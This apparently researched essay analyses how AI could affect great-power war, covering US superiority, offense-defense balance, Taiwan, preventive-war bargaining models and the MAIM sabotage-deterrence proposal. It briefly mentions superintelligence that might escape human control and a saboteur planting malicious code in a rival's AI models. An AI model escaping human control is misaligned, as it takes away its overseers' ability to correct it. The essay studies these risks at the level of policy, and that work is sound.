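US dominance looks far more warlike when measured by the percentage of years great powers spent at war than by the number of wars per year. There were about six great powers at a time before 1945, so a year in which one fought and five stayed at peace counts as mostly peaceful. After 1990 only the United States counts, so any year in which it fought counts entirely as a year at war. The unipolar period had somewhat fewer wars involving a great power per year than the period before 1945, and almost three times as many as the Cold War. But the comparison with the Cold War rests on only three and four wars, so one more or one fewer would change the result considerably.

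Monteiro's explanation is that the United States can now fight weak states without the risk of a larger war. He calls a state a "major power" if it could plausibly avoid defeat by any attacker, as every nuclear-armed state could today, and a "minor power" if it could not. During the Cold War, a minor power threatened by one superpower could turn to the other. Now it has no such sponsor. It also cannot be sure that the United States wants only to preserve existing arrangements, so it may build up its weapons or test how much change Washington will tolerate. If Washington objects, a war may follow. The 2026 war with Iran fits this pattern, because Iran had no nuclear weapons and no great power fought on its side.

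Wohlforth (2012), in *Article Review 17*, replied that the 59 per cent figure was "a very convoluted way to say 'Iraq and Afghanistan'". He considered the years after 1990 the most peaceful since the modern state system formed in the seventeenth century by other measures, such as war deaths or the likelihood that any state is at war. He also thought that dominance made the US interventions possible but not inevitable. After Korea and Vietnam, the United States had turned to proxy wars and covert operations, and it might become more cautious again after Iraq. But he conceded that US strength alone could not explain the peace between major powers, because that peace also depended on the United States choosing to protect other regions.

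In 1999, Wohlforth argued that US superiority makes war less likely, but said his argument was weaker for conflicts between a major power and a smaller state without close US ties. Ukraine was such a state when Russia launched its full-scale invasion in 2022, while Russia has not invaded any member of NATO. US superiority probably deters attacks mainly where the attacker expects the United States to fight.

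Monteiro and Wohlforth disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Superiority gives the United States more freedom to fight weak states, and it may also discourage strong states from fighting the United States or its allies. An essay from the Cato Institute argues that the unipolar period is over because US technology no longer keeps China from being a peer. If that is right, superiority cannot explain why the United States and China have stayed at peace in recent years.

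### What the statistics show

Statistical studies have far more cases because they compare pairs of states. Researchers list every pair in every year, record which pairs clashed, and check whether clashes were more common between equals. *Dangerous Dyads* (a dyad is a pair) did this for 1816 to 1965 and found that war was less likely when one state was overwhelmingly stronger. But this mattered less than whether the two were neighbours, allies or democracies, and how advanced their economies were.

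Such results can change with small choices about the data. *The Balance of Power and War* covers 1816 to 2014 and measures power with a standard index that combines a country's shares of the world's military spending, troops, iron and steel output, energy use, total population and urban population. In the analysis of which state in a pair started a confrontation, the stronger one was more likely to, as balance-of-power theory predicts. In the analysis of whether a pair had a confrontation at all, unequal pairs had fewer, as power transition theory predicts. The chapter does not explain the contradiction, but both results could be true if unequal pairs rarely have confrontations and the stronger state usually starts those that do occur.

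The effect is small in either case. By the chapter's estimates, doubling a state's power relative to another raises the odds that it will start a confrontation by about 6 per cent, while being neighbours, by land or across a short stretch of sea, multiplies those odds by about 23. Most of these confrontations are threats or minor clashes rather than wars.

Hegre's *Gravitating toward War* (2008) found that many studies had neglected the size of the countries. Large, powerful states clash more often because they have more reasons and more means to fight. Hegre's results suggest that unequal pairs are safer than equal ones, but also that an increase in one state's power raises the risk of conflict. A US build-up to restore superiority would then reduce the risk by widening the gap and increase it by adding to US power, and the increase could be larger. China's growth looks risky because it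 both adds to China's power and brings the two countries closer to parity.

The standard index is also a poor guide to military strength. Because it counts steel and people, it had China ahead of the United States by 2007, when few people thought China could win a war between them. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that the ratio of two states' scores predicts the outcome of their disputes barely better than random guessing. They used machine learning on the same data to build a much better measure of each side's prospects. When they repeated an earlier study with this measure, they found, unlike the original, that conflict was always most likely when the state that benefited least from existing arrangements was also much stronger.

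The risk of war may depend less on how equal two states are than on whether the stronger one wants change. When the stronger state is content, it has little to fight for, and a weaker state that wants change has little hope of winning. If this is right, US superiority would keep the peace wherever the United States is content with the status quo. Losing that superiority would be most dangerous where a dissatisfied rival became clearly stronger, and parity there would be less dangerous than Chinese or Russian superiority.

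Some of the link between parity and war may not be causal. Gibler (2017), in *State Development, Parity, and International Conflict*, attributes the link to how, when and where states enter the international system. Their relative strength changes little afterwards, and new states tend to appear in geographical clusters. The Spanish American republics, for example, became independent within a few years of each other, with similar resources and unsettled borders. A statistical study could find that these evenly matched states fought often, even if border disputes caused the wars.

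The averages also include many pairs of countries with no reason to fight, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, an example from IGCC's *Revenge of the Experts*. Beck, King and Zeng suggested in *Improving Quantitative Studies of International Conflict* that the causes of war have tiny effects on most pairs but large effects on the few that are already close to fighting. China and the United States may be one of those few because of Taiwan. The military balance could therefore matter much more for them than its small average effect suggests, but there have been too few similar pairs to measure this directly.

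### Whether AI favours attack or defence

Losing superiority is less dangerous if attacks are hard to carry out. *Offense Defense Balance* (2025) defines the offence-defence balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If the ratio is 3, an attacker needs $30 billion worth of forces to defeat $10 billion worth, so a state that can send $40 billion worth will win. If drones and sensors raise the ratio to 5, the attacker needs $50 billion worth and the same state will fail, although it can still send four times what the defender has deployed.

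The political scientist Robert Jervis thought that war was more likely when attack had the advantage, because of the "security dilemma", in which weapons that one state buys for its own safety frighten its neighbours. The dilemma is less severe if states can tell defensive forces from offensive ones. This is easier with sea mines, which cannot be used to invade a country, than with tanks, which can be used to defend a border or to cross it.

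Besides technology, Stephen Van Evera lists geography, military doctrine, alliances and the structure of societies as influences on the offense-defense balance. He also concluded from three historical case studies that leaders' beliefs about the balance affect the risk of war even more than the actual balance does. Defensive weapons can be dangerous too. The forum post *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance, Pt 1* gives the example of anti-ballistic missiles, which could protect an attacker from retaliation.

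Drones and sensors seem to have made it harder to take ground, as in Ukraine, and easier to destroy targets from a distance, as in the war with Iran. AI may therefore let a state punish an enemy it cannot conquer. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts fear AI will also help attackers invent new biological weapons, against which mines and drones are useless.

The offense-defense balance can also change as both sides invest more. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, built simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both, more investment by the two sides helps the attacker when spending is low and the defender when it is high. An article in War on the Rocks uses software flaws to explain this. At first, more searching mainly helps the attacker find flaws the defender has missed, but eventually the defender finds them all and leaves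 none to exploit.

Suppose a program has ten flaws and both sides search equally hard. The attacker gets in if it finds a flaw that the defender has missed. If each side has a 1 per cent chance of finding any given flaw, the attacker gets in about 10 per cent of the time. If the chance is 50 per cent, the attacker gets in 94 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent the attacker finds almost every flaw, but so does the defender, and the attacker's success rate falls back to about 10 per cent.

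On land, too, when both armies are small, the defender has to leave gaps that a somewhat larger attacking force can push through, but when both are large enough, the defender can cover the whole front. Russian columns drove deep into thinly defended parts of Ukraine in early 2022, but by 2024 the front was dense with mines and drones and both armies advanced slowly. AI could help to create such dense defences by letting one operator control many drones. Although drones in large numbers favour defence, they don't protect a state that hasn't bought any.

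A moderate advantage for attackers could be worse than a very large one. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a small, cheap force is enough to deter attack. They do worst when attack has a moderate advantage, because deterrence then requires heavy spending and the wars that still occur are large. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less costly.

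Nobody knows which of these situations AI will produce. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues interviewed senior national security leaders and experts for *AI and International Security* (2026), a paper from OpenAI, and none of the interviewees was confident that they could predict AI's effects.

If AI makes it harder for any state to attack, the United States will be less able to fight wars like the ones Monteiro counted, and many small states will be safer from it and from their neighbours. But the United States also has to attack to rescue allies, as it did when it drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. Dense drone defences might have helped Kuwait stop the Iraqi invasion, but if Iraq had set them up after seizing the country, Kuwait would have been much harder to liberate. Strong defences therefore favour a state that seizes weakly held territory quickly and then digs in.

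### Taiwan

China claims Taiwan, a self-governing island of about 23 million people, and has never ruled out taking it by force. The strait between them is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. An invader would have to cross it by ship or aircraft, land at one of a few suitable places and keep its troops supplied for weeks. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no treaty obligation to defend it, and deliberately leaves open whether it would fight.

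US superiority helps deter a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, because Chinese leaders must expect US submarines and aircraft to sink much of the invasion fleet. It also discourages a blockade, because the US Navy could escort merchant ships to the island. Uncertainty about US intervention restrains Taiwan as well, since its government could not be sure of US help if it declared independence.

This superiority was already doubtful before AI made much difference. A war game that CSIS published in 2023 simulated a Chinese invasion of Taiwan 24 times. Taiwan stayed independent of China in most rounds, but the United States and its allies lost dozens of ships and hundreds of aircraft. Such losses are hardly acceptable, though the prospect of a US victory may still deter China, because it would lose its invasion fleet.

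Further erosion of US military superiority could change China's chance of a successful invasion. That chance depends on how likely US forces are to intervene and on how the invasion would go with and without them.

| | Chance that US forces intervene | Chinese success if they do | Chinese success if they do not | Overall chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US superiority | 70% | 20% | 80% | 38% |
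| Superiority lost | 50% | 50% | 80% | 65% |
| Superiority lost, strong Taiwanese defences | 50% | 25% | 40% | 33% |

In the second case, US intervention would do less to stop an invasion. Chinese leaders would also think intervention less likely, because a president who expected heavy losses might stay out. If the president did intervene, US commanders would have more reason to strike missile launchers on the Chinese mainland early, which would widen the war. Taiwan's government would have to arm more heavily or make concessions to Beijing. The third case is about as unfavourable to China as the first, even though the United States has not regained its superiority.

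Drones could provide much of that defence. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the Pacific, spoke of turning the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion until more US forces arrived. At the price of Ukraine's drone boats, $1 billion would buy roughly 3,300, and if one in 20 hit a ship, there would be about 165 hits. China has several dozen large landing ships and would have to add civilian ferries to carry an invasion force. That fleet would have to keep crossing the strait despite its losses, whereas Russia's Black Sea Fleet could retreat to safer ports.

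Short-range drones and mines also do not threaten the Chinese mainland, so buying them would create a less severe security dilemma than buying long-range missiles. They would already be on the island when a war began, while US ships and aircraft would have to fight their way in. Unlike Ukraine, which can get supplies through Poland, Taiwan could not count on being resupplied during a war, so it would need its stocks in place beforehand.

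China would attack these defences. Its missiles would hit warehouses and launch sites first, its jammers would cut the drones' radio links, and its own swarms could search for the crews. Taiwan would have to scatter its drones, hide them and give them enough autonomy to work without a link. But hidden drones will not deter Chinese leaders who do not know about them or do not believe in them, whereas the carriers that the United States sent in 1996 were easy to notice.

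Chinese leaders may also accept more losses than a simple calculation suggests. Lebow, in *The Past and Future of War*, used data on wars since 1648 to argue that rising and dominant powers have fought far more often for standing than for security or material gain. If Beijing regards Taiwan as a matter of national standing, a low chance of success might not deter it. Lebow still expects wars between such powers to become much rarer, because war is no longer a good way to pursue these aims.

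A smaller attack would be harder to deter. The National Interest's *Another Long Peace?* argues that limited war is more likely between the United States and China than it was between the United States and the Soviet Union. Leaders may believe they can contain a fight over ships or small islands more easily than a tank battle in Germany. China could probably seize Taiwan's Kinmen islands, which lie within a few kilometres of the Chinese coast, before defenders on the main island could do much to stop it.

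Drones also give Taiwan little help against a blockade. Taiwan imports nearly all of its energy, and Chinese missiles, mines and drones could keep merchant ships away just as Taiwanese ones could keep landing ships away. The United States would then have to bring ships through dangerous waters, and China would have the defender's advantage. Larger reserves of fuel and food would let Taiwan hold out longer, but ending a long blockade would still require US ships and aircraft, or other pressure on China.

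## How an expected shift in power can lead to war

Even if parity is as safe as superiority, the change from one to the other may tempt the declining side into a preventive war. A deal with its rival may not remove the temptation, because nobody can make the rival keep the deal later. Working through this theory with simple numbers helps to show what kind of AI progress would be dangerous.

### Why states should be able to avoid war

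The political scientist James Fearon asked in 1995 why rational leaders ever go to war. Wars kill people and cost money, so both sides would do better to agree on the likely result in advance and avoid fighting.

Suppose two states both want a prize worth 1, such as a territory they could divide. The first state would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take the whole prize. War costs each side c, in the same units. Fighting is worth p − c to the first state and 1 − p − c to the second. If p is 0.5 and c is 0.1, each can expect 0.4 from a war. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 0.4, such as an even split or 55 to 45. Higher costs widen the range of possible deals.

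Fearon gave three reasons why states might still fail to agree. They may disagree about who would win, because each hides some of its strength and exaggerates the rest. What they are disputing may be hard to divide, though he thought states could usually offer something else to compensate. Or one state may be unable to commit to keeping the deal. Robert Powell, another political scientist, showed in 2006 that this commitment problem can cause a war even when each side knows exactly how strong the other is and what it wants.

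### The commitment problem in numbers

Now suppose the first state is rising. Its chance of winning a war is p today and will be p′ later. The declining state gives the future a weight of δ and the present a weight of 1 − δ, so if δ is 0.9, it cares nine times as much about the future as about today. It has to compare three amounts:

1. If it fights now and wins, it keeps the prize for good. Fighting is worth 1 − p − c.
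2. If it keeps the peace, the most the rising state can offer it today is the whole prize, which is worth 1 − δ.
3. Later, the rising state will concede only enough to prevent a war. That is what the declining state could then expect from fighting, 1 − p′ − c, which is worth δ(1 − p′ − c) today.

Peace is therefore worth at most (1 − δ) + δ(1 − p′ − c). The declining state fights if war is worth more than that, which simplifies to:

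δp′ − p > (1 − δ)c

The rising state would be willing to promise the declining state a larger share later, since a war now would hurt both. But once the rising state is stronger, it will have no reason to keep the promise, and no court can enforce it.

With p at 0.5, δ at 0.9 and c at 0.1, a small rise keeps the peace and a large one does not:

| Rising state's chance of winning later | Value of fighting now | Most that peace can be worth | Declining state's choice |
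|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.415 | Peace |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.19 | War |

The break-even point is about 0.57. The declining state does not have to be sure that its rival will rise. If the rising state's odds might jump from 0.50 to 0.80 but would otherwise stay the same, war becomes the better choice for the declining state once the chance of a jump exceeds about 22 per cent. A leader who thinks a rival's breakthrough is unlikely could therefore still have a reason to attack.

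The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If the same rise from 0.50 to 0.80 came in six steps of 0.05, and the two states could renegotiate after each, no step would be large enough to make war worthwhile for the declining state. The rising state could make up for each of its rival's small losses with a concession at the time. Preventive war is therefore a much smaller danger if drones and targeting software wear down US superiority over a decade than if one country makes a sudden leap.

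A gradual shift in power can include a sudden change. In the previous section's Taiwan example, a Chinese invasion was most likely to succeed after the United States had lost its superiority and before Taiwan had strong defences. During that period, Beijing would be the declining side and would have a reason to invade before Taiwan's drones arrived. Taiwan would be safer if it bought the drones while US forces could still protect it.

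### What war costs, and why nuclear weapons matter

In this model, somewhat higher losses from war do little to prevent one. If c doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, the break-even point moves only from 0.567 to 0.578. The declining state would lose more by fighting now, but it would also be in a weaker position later, because the rising state could exploit the declining state's greater fear of war.

But if the costs of war are high enough, no expected shift in power can make fighting worthwhile for the declining state. That state can always give up the whole prize, so peace is worth at least zero to it. Fighting is worth less than zero if c is greater than 1 − p. With even odds, this happens once war costs more than half of what the prize is worth. A nuclear war would cost far more than almost any prize is worth.

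History fits this fairly well. Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not try to keep its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union, even though it faced an enormous shift in power. American officials considered striking China's nuclear sites before China's first test in 1964 and decided against it. Israel did bomb reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. All three targets were much weaker than their attackers and had no nuclear weapons.

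The weak point in the argument about nuclear war is its assumption that losing the prize is the worst thing that can happen to a state in peacetime. Leaders who expect a rival to overthrow them or end their country's independence may consider that at least as bad as war. Some writers on superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) think it would create this kind of fear.

### What leaders would have to believe about AI

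Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask when the race for AGI could lead to preventive war. Both work at RAND, and Jack Clark of Anthropic quotes the published version of their study at length in his newsletter. According to Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, they identify four variables. Each has a counterpart in the model above, and can be applied to AI:

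| Variable | Counterpart in the model | What would raise the risk | What would lower it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expected shift in power | How far and how fast p rises, and how likely that is | AGI brings explosive growth and a lasting military lead | Armed forces and companies adopt AI slowly, so followers can catch up |
| How well an attack would work | Whether it would really stop the rise | Progress depends on a few huge data centres | Developers spread, harden and duplicate their data centres |
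| What an attack would cost | c | A covert cyberattack seems enough | The rival has nuclear weapons and would retaliate |
| Whether conflict looks inevitable | The assumption that a stronger rival will use its strength | Leaders expect the rival to conquer or coerce them | Leaders expect the rival to leave them alone |

The first and last variables depend on what leaders believe about AGI, which does not yet exist. Burdette and Demelash find the odds of an attack highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a durable lead for whoever builds it first. Leaders might attack because of these beliefs even if they turned out to be false, and would not attack if they held none of them, even if their rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

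Burdette and Demelash concluded from three scenarios that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to attack to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, the published version of their analysis, reaches the same conclusions. Although the state without AGI has more to fear, a state that already had AGI would be surer of the stakes because it would have seen what the technology can do. AGI might also make an attack easier. The US nuclear monopoly is a reason for caution about this argument, since the United States let the Soviet Union end it.

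In 2025, Burdette and other RAND researchers made a similar judgement about AI more generally. Writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, they considered six ways AI could cause a major war and thought it probably would not.

Doubts about how much AI would change the balance of power also lower the estimate. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics, including Fearon and Scharre, for the point that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they affect a war. If so, a laboratory breakthrough would reach the battlefield in steps, leaving time to negotiate after each one.

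The people who would decide show signs of both belief and doubt. President Trump has said "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. Michael Mazarr, also of RAND, doubts that either government is close to acting on such ideas. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he writes that US officials assume they are ahead and can stay there, while most accounts of Chinese official thinking describe a gradual contest in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. A leader with that view has no reason to start a war over a data centre.

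Clark points out that telling governments how powerful AI may become could make them more willing to attack, even though it seems obviously right to tell them. Keeping them ignorant is also dangerous, because a government that suddenly learns it is far behind faces the kind of large, abrupt shift in power that makes war worthwhile. Leaders who understood the technology early would at least have time to bargain.

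### When sabotage looks cheaper than war

A state that fears a rival's AI could try to damage the rival's AI project instead of going to war or waiting, and the model can be extended to cover this. With the numbers used above, a rise from 0.50 to 0.80 that was sure to happen would leave the declining state 0.27 worse off. Suppose a cyberattack has a one-in-two chance of preventing the rise, and the effort and retaliation leave the state only 0.01 worse off. The attack is then worthwhile if the chance of the rise is above about 7 per cent, compared with 22 per cent for war.

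A cyberattack is less attractive if it might escalate. If it carries a one-in-ten risk of a war with losses equal to the whole prize, the average loss increases to 0.11, and the attack is worthwhile only if the chance of the rival's rise is above about 81 per cent. The appeal of sabotage therefore depends mostly on how far the attacker expects the conflict to spread, and neither Washington nor Beijing has experience of a serious attack on AI infrastructure to base that estimate on.

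### Deterring a bid for dominance

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments use this temptation to keep the peace. They call the idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without suffering one in return.

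Under MAIM, a state that saw a rival racing for sole control of superintelligence would sabotage the project, first through covert operations to spoil the training of models and, if necessary, through physical attacks on data centres. No state would then attempt such a race, because it would expect to fail. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the leading AI powers are already in this position. They propose making the arrangement more stable, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthening their own country's economy and armed forces.

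Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks the argument into three premises, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, gives each a probability:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (70 per cent).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay US development by at least six months (60 per cent).
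3. If it does, the United States will back down to avoid a world war (60 per cent).

Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that deterrence works as its supporters hope. The same figures imply a 17 per cent chance that China sabotages US projects and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). This outcome is the most likely to lead to war, though in some cases it would be a long exchange of cyberattacks. Delaney's figures are one analyst's guesses, but they put the risk of a serious attack well above what "low in absolute terms" suggests. Much of the difference is probably because Delaney includes cyberattacks, while Burdette and Demelash estimate the risk of war.

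Delaney supports the second premise by pointing to a commitment problem. No promise the United States makes before it gains a decisive advantage would bind it afterwards, and it has sometimes overthrown governments that got in its way. On the other hand, China may expect to copy US models fast enough to avoid falling far behind, and it may fear that a strike on American soil would start a nuclear war. Delaney also notes that influential people in China are more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence.

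### Objections to the sabotage plan

Mazarr had already criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), arguing among other things that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney replies that computing capacity is still concentrated in a few places and easy to damage, and that a saboteur could also plant malicious code, or merely claim to have done so, to make the United States distrust its own models. Delaney is probably right about the next few years if the aim is to cause a delay, but a covert attack could not permanently stop a country determined to rebuild.

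A harder problem is knowing when to act. AI improves continuously, so no single event corresponds to a missile launch, and a state could expand its computing capacity in steps too small to provoke an attack. The rival would have to judge from uncertain intelligence whether the dangerous moment had come. Mazarr and his colleagues fear "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". In defence of the plan, Delaney observes that a vague threat can still deter. NATO has never announced exactly what a Russian jet would have to do for NATO to shoot it down, and Russia is still careful. But the progress of a secret training run is much harder to observe than a jet that both sides can see on radar.

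The comparison with nuclear deterrence also weakens the case for MAIM. As Mazarr argues, peace in the Cold War came from each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, so neither had to act first. MAIM instead depends on a readiness to attack first. It could also encourage a state to race faster, because reaching superintelligence before the saboteur struck might let it block the strike.

Supporters and critics of deterrence by sabotage disagree about how to build and protect data centres. Sabotage can deter only if it is possible, so Delaney lists measures that would make it easier: building data centres far from towns and military bases, where an attack would kill fewer people, and not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on. People who think sabotage would lead to war want data centres hardened and dispersed. Frelinger and Mueller (2026)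 take this view in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare for AI-enabled attacks, without trying to slow AI down or necessarily trying to win the race.

Hardening makes an attack less likely to succeed, and so less tempting. But it also removes a vulnerability that is one of the few things that might slow a race. Which effect matters more depends on how dangerous the race itself is. Anyone who thinks superintelligence might escape human control has a stronger reason to leave the vulnerability in place. If the main danger is a war between nuclear powers, hardening is the better choice, unless a government announces it so suddenly that the rival decides to strike before the work is finished.

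*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that racing to superintelligence is a mistake. It claims that a state can race without a significant risk of major war only if its rivals do not understand what is at stake, it can keep the project secret, or its rivals think they can win. Secrecy is probably impossible at the necessary scale. The belief that superintelligence would be decisive makes a race attractive and would also make a rival attack. A close race avoids this problem, but neither side can count on winning it.

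Their argument applies most strongly if governments believe that superintelligence would be decisive. If they do not, they have less reason to race or attack. The most dangerous case is when one government races because it sees a decisive advantage and thinks the other has not noticed, and the other suddenly does. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) finds more room for cooperation in his game models of the race when he includes risks that both countries share, such as losing control of AI or letting it spread to terrorists.

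### Showing restraint

The other way to weaken the motive for a preventive attack is to convince the rival that it has less to fear. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival, even if it could. Patell and Guest argue that governments should weigh this strategy against the others, but do not claim that it is the best one.

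They model the problem as a game. The United States is either "restrained" or "aggressive", and only it knows which. It first sends a signal, such as a promise or a costly gesture. The rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival does not attack, the United States gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it. The rival would rather fight a preventive war than be dominated.

Most signals fail in this game because an aggressive state would send them too. If the United States spent a large sum to prove its good intentions, its rival would learn nothing, because an aggressive United States would have even more reason to spend the money. Avoiding an attack now would let it dominate everyone later. A signal works better if it ensures that dominating others later would harm the United States, but the harm has to exceed everything the United States could gain by dominating. Damage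 to its reputation may matter little once it no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

Promises are also unreliable because intentions change, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem. A new president may want different things, and so may the same president after gaining enormous power. A rival would like to believe the White House's rejection of "global domination" in its 2025 strategy, but the administration gave up little by making that statement, and it does not bind the next administration.

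Patell and Guest suggest measures that could begin now. AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. The government could appoint officials known for restraint, and Congress could take back some control over decisions to use force. Such laws would need careful wording. One earlier bill defined a significant armed conflict as a combat operation that involves members of the armed forces and that lasts more than a week or that the president expects to last that long. An attack by AI-directed weapons might fall outside this definition, because it might involve no troops and be over in hours.

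Patell and Guest's more ambitious proposals aim to remove the United States' option of dominating its rivals. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. It could also build "active shields", weapons that can fire only after an enemy has attacked. Rivals would need to verify that the shields worked as described and that the United States had no secret arsenal. Both sides would look for ways to fool the sensors. Patell and Guest accept that a US government is very unlikely to agree to any of these proposals today.

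Few of these measures would reassure a rival that was sure the United States could and would crush it. But real leaders will be much less certain, so small changes in what they believe could matter. Suppose China considers domination four times as bad as a war that would certainly prevent it. It would then attack if it thought the chance of domination was above 25 per cent. That chance is the product of three others: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, and that it will use it against China. If Beijing puts these at 70, 70 and 60 per cent, the chance of domination is about 29 per cent and it attacks. If diplomacy and new laws lower the last figure to 50 per cent, the chance of domination falls to 24.5 per cent, which is too low for China to attack.

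Steps meant to reassure a rival can also backfire. The rival might take new rules for AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons are nearly ready, which would raise the first two figures and lower the third. Rivals may not distinguish between the US government and private companies. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military writers treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of US state power, so boasts by an American AI company could undo some of the work of US diplomats.

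The bargaining model also leaves out motives such as national pride. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* suggests that pride may make leaders refuse to give up any sovereignty, even when an agreement depends on it. Intrusive inspections and chips held abroad would therefore be hard for any country to accept, especially one that believed it was winning.

Mazarr proposes a less demanding form of restraint. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, cooperate against dangers that both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and watch each other's progress closely. Each would also keep up in AI and protect its own infrastructure, so that neither had to rely on the other's word. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, which would give both sides time to adjust. If it arrived suddenly, these promises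 would be too weak.

The leading state would have to keep any promise of restraint only until its rival caught up. China's best models are only months behind the best American ones, and a government might well accept such a short period of weakness rather than start a war. Reassuring that government would be much harder if AI began to improve itself and the gap grew from month to month.

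## Misjudged strength and faster decisions in a crisis

Two states can go to war even if neither is rising or declining. Each may overestimate its chance of winning, or a crisis may move so fast that leaders act on a false alarm or bad advice. AI could make both mistakes more common, though it could also help leaders avoid them.

### When both sides expect to win

In the bargaining model, a state accepts a deal only if it gets at least what it expects from fighting. Suppose one state puts its chance of winning at 70 per cent, the other puts its own at 60 per cent, and each expects a war to cost it 10 per cent of the stake. The first will want at least 60 per cent of the stake and the second at least 50 per cent, so no division satisfies both. No deal is possible when the two estimates add up to more than 100 per cent plus both sides' expected costs, and here they add up to 130 per cent, above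 the limit of 120 per cent.

If two states' estimates of their own chances of winning a war add up to more than 100 per cent, at least one estimate must be wrong. AI could easily cause such an error. Suppose both states agree that the war would be an even contest without AI, and each has tested its own software but knows little about its opponent's. The first adds 20 points to its chances for its software and the second adds 10, but neither subtracts anything for the other's. Their estimates are then 70 and 60 per cent.

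Higher expected losses deter wars of overconfidence more than they deter preventive wars. If each side expected to lose 20 per cent of the stake, the limit would rise from 1.2 to 1.4, and these two overconfident states could make a deal. Leaders who expect a nuclear war are therefore unlikely to start one out of overconfidence. The danger is greater when they expect a small fight with few losses, and uncrewed weapons make the likely losses look smaller.

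### Why AI strength is hard to measure

AI is harder to count than missiles because outsiders can see little of the data, private code and use of computing clusters that make up progress in it. The political scientist Sarah Kreps makes this point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a volume from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania that she wrote with Miles Brundage and others. Companies also work to schedules that their governments may not control, so outsiders can learn little about a government's intentions from the release of a new model.

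An intelligence agency may misjudge a rival's model even with direct access to it. Pruet and colleagues note in their OpenAI paper that recent models can do many tasks only if they get enough computing power to think a problem through, so an agency that tested a model with little computing power could underestimate it. Small differences in ability can also have sudden effects. Suppose an opponent sets a trap that looks like an opportunity until the sixth move. Software that plans five moves ahead would recommend walking into it, while software that plans seven moves ahead would not, even though the two might score almost the same on a general test.

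Pruet and colleagues suggest that governments track how much model output a country can produce at a given quality and how quickly it could redirect its computing power in an emergency. Such measures would make AI resources easier to compare, but they would not show how well officers use those resources.

A state could try to correct its rival's misjudgement by demonstrating what it can do. This works for an aircraft carrier, which is still useful after the enemy has seen it. But if a state proves that it can break into its rival's air defence network, the rival will look for the flaw and repair it. A new jamming technique or a program that recognises a particular decoy also loses value once the enemy knows about it. States therefore have a reason to hide their best capabilities. Because outsiders cannot check, a state can claim abilities it does not have, which makes honest claims less convincing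 too.

### Trusting a new system too much, then too little

Commanders' confidence in their own AI probably depends on how long they have used it. Horowitz, in his 2026 article on strategic stability, describes a cycle with three stages:

1. Overtrust. A new system arrives amid high expectations, and people think it works better than it does. They stop looking for its errors and let it make judgements that they should make themselves, a habit called automation bias.
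2. Undertrust. Accidents and disappointments lower expectations while the technology continues to improve, so it now works better than people think.
3. Calibration. With experience, people's expectations come to match what the system can do.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews trusted the system's identification of aircraft too much and shot down friendly planes. In the American Civil War, leading Union generals trusted newer weapons too little. They preferred muzzle-loading rifles although breech-loading and repeating rifles were already reliable, and their army probably fought less well as a result.

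Horowitz considers overtrust the most dangerous stage for strategic stability. A government might rely on an unproven algorithm to warn of an attack, or take more chances in a crisis because it believes AI shows it everything its opponent does. Undertrust is also risky, because officers might ignore a system that could have exposed a false alarm. Horowitz thinks training could shorten the first two stages. He offers the cycle as a way of thinking rather than a finding, and there is little evidence yet about AI in the most sensitive military roles.

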